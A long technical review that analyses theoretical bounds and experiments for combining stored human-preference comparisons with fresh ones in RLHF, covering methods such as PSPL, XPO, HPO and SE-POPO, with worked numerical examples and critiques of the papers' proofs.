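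The bound also contains no measure of coverage. With $\gamma=0.16$ and $N=1{,}000$, $\delta_2$ is about $10^{-64}$, so the bound implies practically no regret after the first fresh comparison, whatever the stored pairs were about. But a thousand comparisons of A with B cannot ensure this if the best answer might be C. The paper argues that visit counts replace a coverage coefficient, but its proof treats every state as if it appeared in all $N$ stored comparisons.

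The proof also does not establish the dependence on $T$. When it compares the sampled model with the true one, it bounds the error in the transitions but omits the error in the rewards, which the comparisons are supposed to reduce. The conclusion cannot be right for finite $\lambda$, because the stored and fresh labels come from the same rater. With answers A and B and $\lambda=5$, the rater prefers the worse answer 16% of the time, and the average simple regret stays at about 0.03 however many comparisons the learner requests.

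#### Control tasks and image generation

The control experiments use RiverSwim, in which a swimmer must work upstream to reach a large reward, and MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The raters are again artificial. With 1,000 stored comparisons, $b=10$ and $\lambda=50$, PSPL had lower simple regret than two earlier algorithms, Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) and Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (LPbRL). Regret also fell with more stored comparisons and with a sharper or more knowledgeable rater. The results are averages of five runs.

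DPS is the more useful baseline because its initial models are built from the same stored data as PSPL's. LPbRL starts with no data, so PSPL's advantage over it includes any benefit from the 1,000 comparisons. The tests with wrong values of $b$ and $\lambda$ repeat those for warmPref-PS, including the one where the true $\lambda$ is 1,000.

The image experiment is the only one in either paper with human labels. Its stored data are 50,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset in which people chose between two images generated from the same prompt. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in steps, and PSPL treats the 50 steps as one trajectory. Each step has three features: how well the final image matches the prompt, the size of the predicted noise, and the step's position in the sequence. Because every trajectory has the same number of steps, the position feature adds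 up to the same total for every image and cancels in every comparison, so a linear reward can distinguish images only by the other two features.

A program rather than a person labelled the fresh comparisons in the online phase. It acts as a rater with unlimited sharpness and knowledge, always choosing the image with the higher automatic score, a weighted sum of 70% ImageReward and 30% an aesthetic rating. The same score is used to evaluate the final images, and each result is an average over ten generations. PSPL scored higher than DPS on the example prompts and took 3.7 hours to train, compared with 3.5 hours for DPS.

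This shows that PSPL can run on an image model and that it gets closer than DPS to a target that its simulated rater reveals without error. It provides no evidence about people whose judgements are noisy or mistaken, the case the rater model was built for. The experiment also uses far more data than a developer who can afford 2,000 labels would have. It runs 100,000 episodes for each cluster of prompts, so the simulated rater answers twice as many comparisons per cluster as the whole human store contains.

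## How can stored comparisons be built into exploration for language models?

warmPref-PS and PSPL explore by drawing reward weights from the learner's current beliefs. That is practical with a handful of features, but a language model has billions of parameters and nobody can keep accurate beliefs about all of them. Researchers working with language models therefore change which answers the raters compare, or add a term to the training loss.

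### A main policy and an exploring partner

Xiong and colleagues analyse a practice that some developers already follow. The Llama 2 team, for example, started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, collected about 1.4 million more, and kept the old ones in the training mix throughout. The algorithm works in $T$ batches of $m$ comparisons:

1. It fits a reward function to all comparisons so far, stored and fresh, and computes the best policy for that reward with the KL penalty. This is the main policy, and it uses neither optimism nor pessimism.
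2. It chooses a second policy, the enhancer.
3. For each of $m$ prompts it samples one answer from each policy, asks a rater which is better, and adds the result to the data.

After the last batch, the developer picks the main policy that performs best on a validation set. Only the main policy has to be good, so the enhancer can give poor answers if they are informative.

If the store already covers the optimal policy well, the enhancer can simply be the reference policy. With linear rewards, at least one of the main policies $\pi_t$ then satisfies, up to constants,

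$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+w\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)-\bar\phi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\|_{\Lambda_t^{-1}}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed reward differences. The norm is the coverage measure from the offline bound, except that $\Lambda_t$ also includes fresh comparisons. Xiong and colleagues assume that the store alone makes this norm at most $C(mT)^{-p}$ for some constant $C$ and some $p$ between 0 and 1. They show that $p$ is about one half when the stored and fresh sets are similar in size, as they were for Llama 2.

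In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the store holds 50,000 comparisons of A with B. If the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, the optimal policy always gives A, and $c=1$, then the norm is 0.33 for the store alone, because it has no comparisons of a plain answer with a technical one. If the developer pairs A with an answer from the reference policy in all 2,000 fresh comparisons, about 667 of them compare A with C, and the norm falls to 0.013.

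When the store covers the optimal policy poorly, Xiong and colleagues choose the enhancer to maximise the uncertainty about its reward relative to the main policy. They also limit its KL divergence from the main policy to what the information gained justifies. Even with no stored data, about $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons reduce the gap to $\varepsilon$. For a neural network, however, the uncertainty has no closed form, so developers use substitutes. Anthropic's team paired models from different stages of training, and the Llama 2 team varied the sampling temperature. Another option is to sample $n$ answers from the main policy and keep the one a reward model scores highest. With $n=8$, the enhancer's KL divergence from the main policy is at most 1.2.

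Neither result shows how much a developer gains from stored comparisons that cover some of the relevant answers and miss others, which is the likely situation. One result requires the stored comparisons to cover the optimal policy, and the other gives the same bound with or without them. Partial coverage should help less than covering the optimal policy but more than having no stored comparisons.

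### XPO: optimism in the DPO loss

Relying on random sampling to explore can fail badly when the KL penalty is weak. Online DPO samples two answers from the current model in each round, asks a rater to compare them, and refits the DPO loss. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that for any KL strength $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a problem with only two answers where online DPO has a constant probability of keeping a gap of at least 1/8 for the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. At $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

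For example, suppose the reference policy almost always gives $y_1$, which has reward 0, and gives $y_2$, which has reward 1, once in a million answers. At $\beta=0.01$ the optimal policy gives $y_2$ almost always. Its $J$ is 0.86 after the KL penalty, compared with practically zero for the reference policy. But online DPO has a 99.6% chance of never sampling $y_2$ in 2,000 rounds. At $\beta=0.1$ missing $y_2$ hardly matters, because the optimal policy's $J$ is then only 0.002.

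Their own method, XPO, makes two changes to online DPO. It samples one answer from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference, and it adds an optimism term to the loss. After $t$ rounds it minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell_i(\pi)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on comparison $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. The first sum is smaller when the policy gives less probability to the answers that the reference produced, which leaves more for other answers.

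In the example, the first rounds compare $y_1$ with itself, so the DPO loss is the same for every policy. The optimism term alone therefore determines the update and moves probability to $y_2$. The next round probably compares $y_2$ with $y_1$, and the rater's choice is the first evidence about $y_2$. If $y_2$ keeps losing, the DPO loss moves the probability back. Offline DPO can also move probability to an answer that no rater has seen, but it collects no new comparisons to test whether that answer is good. XPO encourages such moves and then collects those comparisons.

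The term counts as optimism because DPO's formula for the reward adds $\beta\log Z(x)$ to a quantity that rises with the answer's probability under the optimal policy. $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value of $J$ that any policy can achieve on the prompt. If an answer's reward is fixed, a lower probability implies a higher $\beta\log Z(x)$. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore favors the one whose implied rewards allow the highest value of $J$.

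XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, which is the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ over all policies and answers when the data distribution $\mu$ is chosen to make that ratio as small as possible. In the example, an even split between $y_1$ and $y_2$ keeps the ratio at 2 or below. If $\mu$ is instead the reference policy, the ratio for always answering $y_2$ is a million. The theorem covers any task with deterministic transitions, including text, but it assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. This is hard because the optimism term makes the loss nonconvex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as $\beta$ shrinks.

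Xie and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds if the developer adds comparisons from the reference policy or another fixed policy. But the guarantee does not improve, because the bound has no term for the extra data.

### HPO step by step

HPO, by Bose and colleagues, adds stored comparisons to XPO and includes them in the bound. The developer sets $\alpha$, the number $\gamma$ of stored pairs in each update, and a rule for producing the second answer. The current policy $\pi_t$ and the sampling policy $\tilde\pi_t$ both start as the reference policy. Round $t$ goes as follows.

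1. The learner draws a prompt and samples one answer from $\pi_t$ and one from $\tilde\pi_t$.
2. A rater picks the better answer. The learner adds the comparison to the fresh set $F_t$, which now holds $t$ comparisons.
3. The learner draws $\gamma$ comparisons at random, with replacement, from the store. This set, $S_t$, replaces the previous round's draw.
4. It samples another $t+\gamma$ answers from $\tilde\pi_t$. This set, $O_t$, needs no labels and is used only for optimism.
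5. It refits the policy by minimising the combined loss

$$\alpha\sum_{(x,y)\in O_t}\log\pi(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\in F_t\cup S_t}\ell_i(\pi)$$

6. It builds the next sampling policy from all the policies so far, for instance by picking one of them at random for each prompt.

When $\gamma=0$, HPO ignores the stored comparisons and reduces to XPO. HyPO uses unlabelled samples to keep the policy close to the reference policy, whereas HPO uses them to move the policy away from answers it already produces.

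The share of stored data falls during training. With $\gamma=2{,}000$ and 2,000 rounds, stored pairs make up almost all of the second sum at the start and half of it at the end. Bose and colleagues warn that too large a $\gamma$ keeps the policy close to the stored behaviour and can hinder exploration, while too small a $\gamma$ makes poor use of the stored data.

The algorithm as written also needs a lot of computation. With these settings, it requires 2,000 labels but about six million unlabelled answers, and it refits the model 2,000 times. A practical version would collect labels in batches, which Xie and colleagues say preserves XPO's guarantee.

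After the last round, HPO returns whichever of its policies has the highest true $J$. The developer has to estimate $J$, because it depends on the true reward, which nobody observes. XPO has the same final step and relies on validation data for it. If that means fresh human labels, this step may take more of them than the learning did, since detecting a reward difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600 comparisons. XPO's developer can skip this step, because the proof bounds the average gap of all the policies. A learner that picks one of them at random for each prompt has a gap no larger than this average, so it needs no validation.

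### The sequential exploration coefficient

In a linear bandit, the matrix of past feature differences shows how much the stored comparisons reduce exploration. A neural network has no such matrix, so Bose and colleagues adapt a more general measure from earlier work, the sequential exploration coefficient. It is large when a policy can fit all the past comparisons and still be badly wrong about the next pair it generates.

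The error of a policy $\pi$ on a pair of answers is the difference between its implied reward gap and the true one:

$$g_\pi(x,y,y')=\big[s_\pi(x,y)-s_\pi(x,y')\big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]$$

The average squared error on the $N$ stored comparisons is

$$C_{\mathrm{off}}(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_\pi(x_i,w_i,l_i)^2$$

and the coefficient is

$$\mathrm{SEC}=\sup_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g_{\pi_t}]\big)^2}{\max\Big\{V^2,\;(t-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}\big[g_{\pi_t}^2\big]+\gamma\,C_{\mathrm{off}}(\pi_t)\Big\}}$$

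The numerator is the squared average error on the pair the learner is about to generate. The first part of the sum in the denominator is the total squared error on pairs from earlier rounds, and the second is the store's contribution. $V$ is the largest absolute value $s_\pi$ can take. The supremum means the coefficient describes the worst possible sequence of policies.

Suppose $V=2$ and a policy's implied reward difference between A and B is wrong by 0.5. If the first round generates that pair, the term without a store is $0.25/4$, or 0.0625. If all stored pairs compare A with B, $C_{\mathrm{off}}$ is 0.25, and with $\gamma=2{,}000$ the denominator rises to 500 and the term falls to 0.0005. If the policy's implied rewards are correct for A and B but wrong for C, $C_{\mathrm{off}}$ is zero and the store does not help. Stored comparisons of two bad answers can still help, because they can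 also show that a policy's implied rewards are wrong.

The definition in the HPO paper also multiplies the stored term by $t-1$. That would count $\gamma$ stored pairs for every past round, although the algorithm keeps only the latest $\gamma$. The version above counts those pairs once, as do the algorithm and the paper's proof for linear rewards.

### The guarantee and the price of a large γ

Suppose the set of policies $\Pi$ contains the optimal one and total rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Theorem 1 of Bose and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

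$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim (V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\gamma/T)\;\mathrm{SEC}\;\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log T}{T}}$$

A larger $\gamma$ lowers the coefficient but raises the factor $(1+\gamma/T)$. With $\gamma=T$ this factor is 2, so the stored comparisons have to halve the coefficient to match XPO. If the developer sets $\gamma=50{,}000$ with only 2,000 fresh comparisons, the factor rises to 26. The theorem also requires a value of $\alpha$ that depends on the coefficient. The developer cannot compute the coefficient, so they would have to tune $\alpha$ instead.

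The theorem can show only a limited benefit from a large store. Once the stored pairs dominate the denominator, the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $1/\gamma$ while $(1+\gamma/T)$ grows in proportion to $\gamma$, so their product levels off. The bound then shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ counts only fresh comparisons. Increasing the number of stored comparisons $N$ does not tighten the bound either, because $C_{\mathrm{off}}$ is an average. For example, 50,000 pairs give the same bound as 500 with the same mix.

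If the 50,000 stored comparisons were as informative as fresh ones, pooling them with 2,000 fresh comparisons should give an error of order $1/\sqrt{52{,}000}$, or 0.0044, before constants. The theorem gives $1/\sqrt{2{,}000}$, or 0.022. The theorem can therefore show that stored comparisons reduce the exploration needed, but not that a large store of good comparisons reduces error as much as the same number of fresh ones would.

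### Comparisons between very unequal answers

The factor $e^{2R}$ is a bigger problem for the developer. With rewards between 0 and 2 and $V=2$, the multiplier in front of the square root is 218. Even if everything under the root except $T$ is 1, the bound after 2,000 fresh comparisons is 4.9, more than twice the range of rewards. It falls below 0.2 only after about 1.2 million comparisons.

Part of the reason is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons between very unequal answers have nearly certain results and so carry little information.

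| Reward range $R$ | Chance that the best answer beats the worst | Information from that comparison, relative to a tie | $e^{2R}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 42% | 55 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.7% | 22,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.02% | 490 million |

Suppose three answers have rewards 10, 9 and 0. The worst answer beats the best about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second-best about once in 8,100. A learner that compares the two good answers only with the worst one needs tens of thousands of comparisons to discover which is better. If it compares them directly with each other, about twenty are enough.

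More generally, to convert an error in an estimated win probability into an error in reward, we divide by the slope of the logistic function. At a reward difference of $R$, this multiplies the error by about $e^R$. The factor in the theorem is the square of this, so some of it probably comes from the proof rather than the difficulty of the problem.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that an online learner can avoid exponential dependence on the reward range by changing what it compares its answers with. Xie and colleagues had described this dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Methods such as XPO take the second answer from the reference policy. Once the current policy wins nearly every time, these comparisons no longer help improve it.

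The SE-POPO algorithm runs in about $R$ stages. Within each stage, the second answer in every comparison comes from a fixed policy, the sampler. In the first stage, the sampler is the reference policy; in each later stage, it is the policy learned in the stage before. The learner explores by being optimistic about its chance of beating the sampler rather than about its reward.

If the sampler is much worse than the best policy, the best policy beats it almost every time. The learned policy soon wins nearly as often, so its reward must exceed the sampler's by at least a constant amount. After about $R$ such improvements, the sampler is good enough for comparisons to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that when an answer's reward exceeds that of the sampler's answer by at most 1, the gap between its reward and the best answer's is at most $20R$ times the gap between their win probabilities.

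SE-POPO's bound on the number of comparisons grows like $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, while the bounds for XPO and HPO grow like $e^{4R}$. At $R=10$, $R^7$ is ten million and $e^{4R}$ is about $2\times10^{17}$. But the main theorem for SE-POPO assumes that the win probability is a linear function of $d$ known features of the pair. It also measures the gap in reward alone and requires the KL strength to shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

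Chen and colleagues also tested a simplified version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with an automatic reward model as the rater. After three iterations the win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%. These margins are modest, but a separate test of the sampling rule supports the explanation more directly. When both answers in each pair came from the current model, iterative DPO reached a 91.2% win rate against the initial model. When one answer always came from the initial model, it reached 89.4%. (The paper's average rewards for the last iteration contradict its text, apparently because two entries in the table are swapped.)

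*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* reduces how strongly regret in dueling bandits depends on $\kappa$, a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Its algorithm, GINOP, chooses the pair of options with the highest sum of estimated rewards and uncertainty about the difference between them. As it learns, both options approach the best one, and comparisons become near-ties, which are the most informative. With $d$ linear features, its cumulative regret is of order $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3$, so $\kappa$ no longer multiplies the term that grows with $T$. But the second term can still be large. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. With ten features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is 22 million and remains larger than the first for about five trillion rounds.

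SE-POPO and GINOP start without any comparisons, and neither theorem has a term for a store. HPO's theorem has one but keeps the exponential factor. Stored comparisons that pair good answers with obviously bad ones would have the same weakness as fresh ones. The store might still give SE-POPO a better first sampler. A developer could fit a policy to the 50,000 old comparisons and use it in place of the reference. If the policy were good, some of the early stages would be unnecessary. This follows the logic of the proof, but the theorem of Chen and colleagues covers only a start from the reference.

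### HPO in a simulated bandit

The evidence for HPO in its original paper comes from a simulation without a language model. Each prompt is a pair of random numbers, and there are 500 possible responses. A small fixed neural network turns each prompt-response pair into 100 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with random weights. The store holds 500 pairs of responses from the reference policy, and $\gamma$ is also 500.

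Bose and colleagues compared HPO with offline and online versions of DPO and of VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization), an optimistic method by Cen and others (2024) used here in place of XPO. They plotted the gap against the total number of comparisons, stored and fresh. HPO's gap at 750 comparisons is thus its gap after 500 stored and 250 fresh ones, while an online learner at the same point has used 750 fresh ones. On this scale, HPO had a much smaller gap than all the baselines. The offline methods did poorly with the same 500 pairs. HPO's cumulative regret, counted from the 500th comparison, grew much more slowly than that of the online methods.

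Counting stored comparisons the same as new ones is a strict test, and the result is better than the theory would suggest, since an online learner could also have used its first 500 comparisons on answers from the reference policy. Some of HPO's advantage may come from optimisation, because its first update uses 500 stored pairs while the online learners start from a batch of five.

The comparison with online VPO shows the benefit of the store, but no baseline isolates the benefit of optimism once the store is available. Online DPO with the same 500 pairs added to its training data would do that. Bose and colleagues also report results for only one value of $\gamma$, so the experiment does not test the trade-off in the theorem. The stored answers came from the reference policy, so the simulation provides little evidence about a store that someone else's model produced.

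## Can combining the two beat the better of them?

HPO's general guarantee depends on a coefficient that a developer cannot compute. For linear rewards, Bose and colleagues replace it with a count that depends only on the features of the stored pairs. They conclude that, in this case, HPO does better than any purely offline or purely online method can. A combined learner can beat both, but under narrower conditions than they state.

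### HPO's claim for linear rewards

Each answer again has $d$ known features, and $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in stored comparison $i$. HPO's analysis uses the average version of the matrix $\Lambda$:

$$\bar\Lambda=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_iz_i^\top$$

This matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors). The eigenvalue $u_j$ is the average squared difference between the two stored answers along direction $j$. If the two answers in every stored pair either both include an example or both omit one, the eigenvalue for that feature is zero.

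A direction counts as poorly covered if $u_j$ is at most of order $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of fresh comparisons, and $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of such directions. With 10,000 fresh comparisons the threshold is about 0.0001. If the stored answers never differ on ten of 100 features and often differ on each of the others, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is 10. (The formal definition in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round, but the proof counts directions as described here.)

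Theorem 4 sets $\gamma$, the number of stored pairs in each update, to the order of $T$. Leaving out logarithms, the gap of the final policy is then at most of order

$$R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}}$$

The factor $d_{\text{hyb}}$ replaces the sequential exploration coefficient. The factor $d$ presumably comes from $\log|\Pi|$, because the number of distinguishable policies grows exponentially with the number of weights.

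Theorems 2 and 3 provide the limits that HPO is supposed to beat. For every purely offline algorithm with $n$ comparisons, there is a problem on which its gap is at least of order $\sqrt{d^2/n}$, and the same holds for every purely online algorithm. Bose and colleagues derive both from known limits for bandits with numerical scores. Take one score for each of two options, add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each, and record only which is higher. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, so the first option wins with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. A learner that sees scores can therefore run any comparison algorithm at a price of two scores per comparison. If that algorithm were too good, it would break the known limit for scores. (The reduction sets the KL strength to zero.)

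Since $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is never larger than $d$, Bose and colleagues conclude that HPO beats both limits whenever $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is clearly smaller than $d$. They add that the stored data doesn't have to contain any of the optimal policy's answers, which is right in principle.

However, the lower bounds do not contain the factor $Re^{2R}$. Even at $R=1$ its square is about 55, so before counting any other constants, HPO's upper bound falls below the limit for online learning only if fewer than one direction in 55 is poorly covered. Both lower bounds are for learners with a single source of data, and the paper has none for hybrid learners, although its abstract claims "matching lower bounds".

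Two further problems remain even without these constants. Both come from calculations made for this report using the December 2024 version of the paper, not from a published source. Bose and colleagues presented the work at a 2025 ICLR workshop with the same claim in the abstract. As of October 2026, there appears to be no corrected version or published reply.

### An online learner can collect the same pairs

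Suppose that whoever built the store chose the pairs by a rule that does not depend on the unknown reward. An example is sampling two answers from a model that has had no preference training. An online learner with a budget of $N+T$ comparisons can follow that rule for its first $N$ comparisons and then run the hybrid algorithm for the other $T$. The whole procedure is a purely online algorithm, so Theorem 3 applies to it. The worst-case gap of the hybrid learner is therefore at least of order

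$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N+T}}$$

Theorem 4 is consistent with this only if $d_{\text{hyb}}/d$ is at least about $T/(N+T)$, and small stores can easily violate that condition. Suppose $d=100$, $T=10{,}000$ and feature vectors have length at most 1. Suppose also that the store holds 100 comparisons, one along each direction, with the largest possible feature difference of 2. Then $u_j=4/100=0.04$ in every direction, far above the threshold of 0.0001, so $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is zero and Theorem 4, read literally, gives a gap of zero. But an online learner could collect those 100 comparisons itself using 1% of its budget, and its worst-case gap is of order $\sqrt{100^2/10{,}100}$, or about 1.

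The contradiction arises partly because $\bar\Lambda$, like $C_{\mathrm{off}}$ earlier, does not depend on the number of stored comparisons. With $\gamma=10{,}000$, HPO would draw each of the 100 stored comparisons about 100 times in every update. The proof treats each draw as new evidence, even though the recorded label never changes.

A large reduction therefore requires many more stored comparisons than new ones. Reducing $d_{\text{hyb}}$ to a tenth of $d$, for example, takes at least nine times as many, ignoring constant factors. For the developer with 50,000 old comparisons and 2,000 new ones, the argument rules out only values of $d_{\text{hyb}}$ below about 4% of $d$, so a large reduction remains possible.

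Combining stored and fresh comparisons may improve little on the better of the two alone, even when the store is large. If the stored pairs cover all directions evenly, a pessimistic offline learner achieves a gap of order $\sqrt{d^2/N}$, and an online learner achieves one of order $\sqrt{d^2/T}$. Since $N+T$ is at most twice the larger of $N$ and $T$, combining them can divide the gap by at most $\sqrt2$, before constants and logarithms. With 50,000 stored and 2,000 fresh comparisons, the gap is about 2% smaller than with the store alone.

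Larger gains are possible when the stored comparisons cover directions unevenly, because the offline learner then has no information about some directions, however many comparisons it has. They are also possible when the choice of stored pairs already reflects which answers are good. If the answers come from a model that someone else has trained on human preferences, most of them are good before anyone reads a label. An online learner starting from nothing could not have chosen those pairs, so the argument above does not apply.

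The argument applies to HPO's simulation, because the stored pairs came from a reference policy with random weights. The results therefore don't suggest that a stored comparison can be worth more than a fresh one.

### Covered directions still count in the bound

The other problem is in the proof of Theorem 4. Before simplifying, Bose and colleagues obtain the bound

$$\mathrm{SEC}\le 2\sum_{j=1}^{d}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{4T}{\gamma u_j+V^2}\right)$$

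where $V$ is the largest reward difference that a policy can imply relative to the reference. They then argue that when $\gamma$ is of order $T$, only the poorly covered directions remain in the sum. But with $\gamma=T$ the fraction is about $4/u_j$ for a covered direction, which is not small.

In the one-step case with $d=100$, $\gamma=T=10{,}000$, $V=1$ and even coverage, $u_j$ is 0.04. Each covered direction contributes about $\ln(101)$, or 4.6, and each uncovered direction contributes $\ln(40{,}001)$, or 10.6. Covering a direction therefore removes a little over half of its contribution, whereas the proof treats the whole contribution as removed.

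No other store would do better here. The squared length of a feature difference is at most 4, so the values $u_j$ add up to at most 4, and the sum of logarithms is smallest when the $u_j$ are equal. Even this ideal store lowers the final bound by only about 7% when $\gamma=T$, because the factor $(1+\gamma/T)$ in Theorem 1 doubles. Choosing $\gamma$ near 2,000 increases the reduction, but only to about 16%.

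Part of this weakness is easy to repair. The proof counts the fresh comparisons as adding $4T$ units of information in every direction, although they can add only $4T$ in total. If that total is divided evenly among the directions, a covered direction contributes 0.7 to the sum and an uncovered one contributes 6.0. The stored data now make a substantial difference, but a hundred covered directions still contribute as much as about twelve uncovered ones. With $\gamma=T$, the repaired sum still grows in proportion to $d$, and good coverage saves only a factor of order $\log T$. This agrees with the earlier result for linear bandits, where a warm start saves only a logarithmic factor until the stored data outweigh the fresh data.

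### Ninety directions out of a hundred

HPO's idea is sound when the store of comparisons is large. Suppose 100 yes-or-no features each add 0.2 to an answer's reward or subtract 0.2 from it, but the developer doesn't know which ones add. The best answer includes exactly the features that add to the reward, and each feature wrongly included or left out lowers the reward by 0.2.

The two answers in each stored comparison differ in only one feature. The 50,000 stored comparisons cover 90 of the features evenly, with about 556 for each. The stored answers never differ in the other ten features, which the developer can see without looking at the labels. The developer can therefore use all 2,000 fresh comparisons on those ten features, with 200 for each. The table gives the expected simple regret if the developer follows the majority for each feature and guesses where there are no data.

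| Data | Comparisons per feature | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 stored | 556 for ninety features, none for ten | 0.9% and 50% | 1.16 |
| 2,000 fresh | 20 | 33% | 6.5 |
| Both | 556 for ninety features, 200 for ten | 0.9% and 7.8% | 0.32 |
| 52,000 fresh | 520 | 1.1% | 0.22 |

The hybrid learner has less than a third of the regret it would have with only the stored comparisons, and about a twentieth of what it would have with only the fresh ones. An online learner would need about 46,000 comparisons to match it. With 52,000, the online learner does slightly better because it can divide its comparisons evenly, which is consistent with the simulation argument.

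Much of the gain comes from choosing the fresh comparisons based on the stored ones. If the developer spread the same 2,000 comparisons over all 100 features, the regret would be 0.80.

A bound that describes this example needs two terms. Write $d_c$ for the number of directions that the store covers and $d_u$ for the number it does not. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_c^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{d_u^2}{T}}$$

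if the learner uses the fresh comparisons only for the uncovered directions. HPO's bound has no counterpart to the first term, so it treats the covered directions as if the learner knew them exactly. They are only known well enough for a certain purpose. If the developer needed a regret of 0.01, 556 comparisons per feature would be too few, and fresh comparisons would be necessary for all 100 features.

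### Lower bounds and gains with numerical rewards

Reinforcement learning with numerical rewards has a longer history of such results. They mostly concern problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, where the learner must find out how actions lead from one state to another. It is convenient to count trajectories in units of

$$m=\frac{H^3S}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap. Without stored data, the best online algorithms need about $A\,m$ trajectories when $\varepsilon$ is small, leaving out constants and logarithms as in all the counts below.

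*Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that starts with a known policy $\mu$ instead of stored data. The learner can run $\mu$ or any other policy, and every trajectory counts towards its total. Let $C^*$ be the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of the optimal policy's probability of reaching that state and action at that step to $\mu$'s. A learner that only runs $\mu$ and then applies a pessimistic offline method needs about $C^*m$ trajectories. One that explores without using $\mu$ needs $A\,m$.

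There is a proof that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than $\min\{C^*,A\}\,m$, up to constants. Combining the two approaches therefore can't improve on the better one's worst case by more than a constant factor.

The proof uses a collection of separate bandit problems, one for each state and step. Suppose each has 20 actions and $\mu$ chooses evenly among the first five, one of which is optimal. Then $C^*$ is 5. A learner that knows $\mu$ can ignore the other 15 actions, but it still has to test all five. Running $\mu$ already tests them, so cleverer exploration doesn't help further. For comparisons, the simulation argument gives a similar result: if every comparison is counted, including the stored ones, the hybrid learner cannot beat the best online learner in the worst case.

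#### Gains from partial coverage

Xie and colleagues suggest that their negative result may depend on $\mu$ covering everything the optimal policy does. They therefore also consider a $\mu$ that provides coverage only up to step $h_*$, with largest ratio $C$. Their algorithm, HOOVI, works in two stages:

1. It follows $\mu$ up to step $h_*$ and then explores optimistically, to learn what to do in the remaining steps.
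2. It runs $\mu$ again for the first $h_*$ steps and applies a pessimistic offline method to them, using cautious estimates of the value of what follows.

For small $\varepsilon$ it needs about

$$m\left[\frac{h_*}{H}\,C+\Big(1-\frac{h_*}{H}\Big)^{3}A\,C^2\right]$$

trajectories. With 20 steps, 100 actions, $h_*=18$ and $C=2$, that is $2.2\,m$, against $100\,m$ for online learning from scratch. Running $\mu$ alone gives no guarantee. Replacing its last two steps with random actions would give one, but the coverage ratio could then grow by a factor of $100^2$. The comparison depends on the numbers, however. At $h_*=10$ HOOVI needs about $51\,m$, and if $C$ is also 4 it needs about $202\,m$, which is worse than ignoring $\mu$.

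Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, use an actual store of $N$ trajectories from an unknown policy, and the gaps in its coverage can occur at any step. They define $C^*(\sigma)$ as the smallest possible coverage ratio after setting aside states and actions that account for at most a fraction $\sigma$ of the optimal policy's steps. A larger $\sigma$ leaves out more of the badly covered part, so the ratio for the rest is lower. Their algorithm has three stages:

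1. It spends a third of its fresh trajectories on estimating where different policies lead, and estimates from half of the store where the stored trajectories went.
2. It spends another third on a mixture of policies that imitates the store and the last third on one that explores the rest of the environment.
3. It applies a pessimistic offline method to the other half of the store and the fresh trajectories from the second stage.

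With $T$ fresh trajectories, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ if, for some $\sigma$,

$$N+T\gtrsim C^*(\sigma)\,m\qquad\text{and}\qquad T\gtrsim A\,\min\{H\sigma,1\}\,m$$

Here $H\sigma$ is the average number of steps per trajectory that the optimal policy spends in the set-aside part. With 20 steps and 100 actions again, suppose the store lacks 0.5% of the optimal policy's steps but covers the rest with a ratio of 2. Then $H\sigma$ is 0.1, and the learner needs about $10\,m$ fresh trajectories instead of $100\,m$. A purely offline learner has no guarantee, because $C^*(0)$ is infinite.

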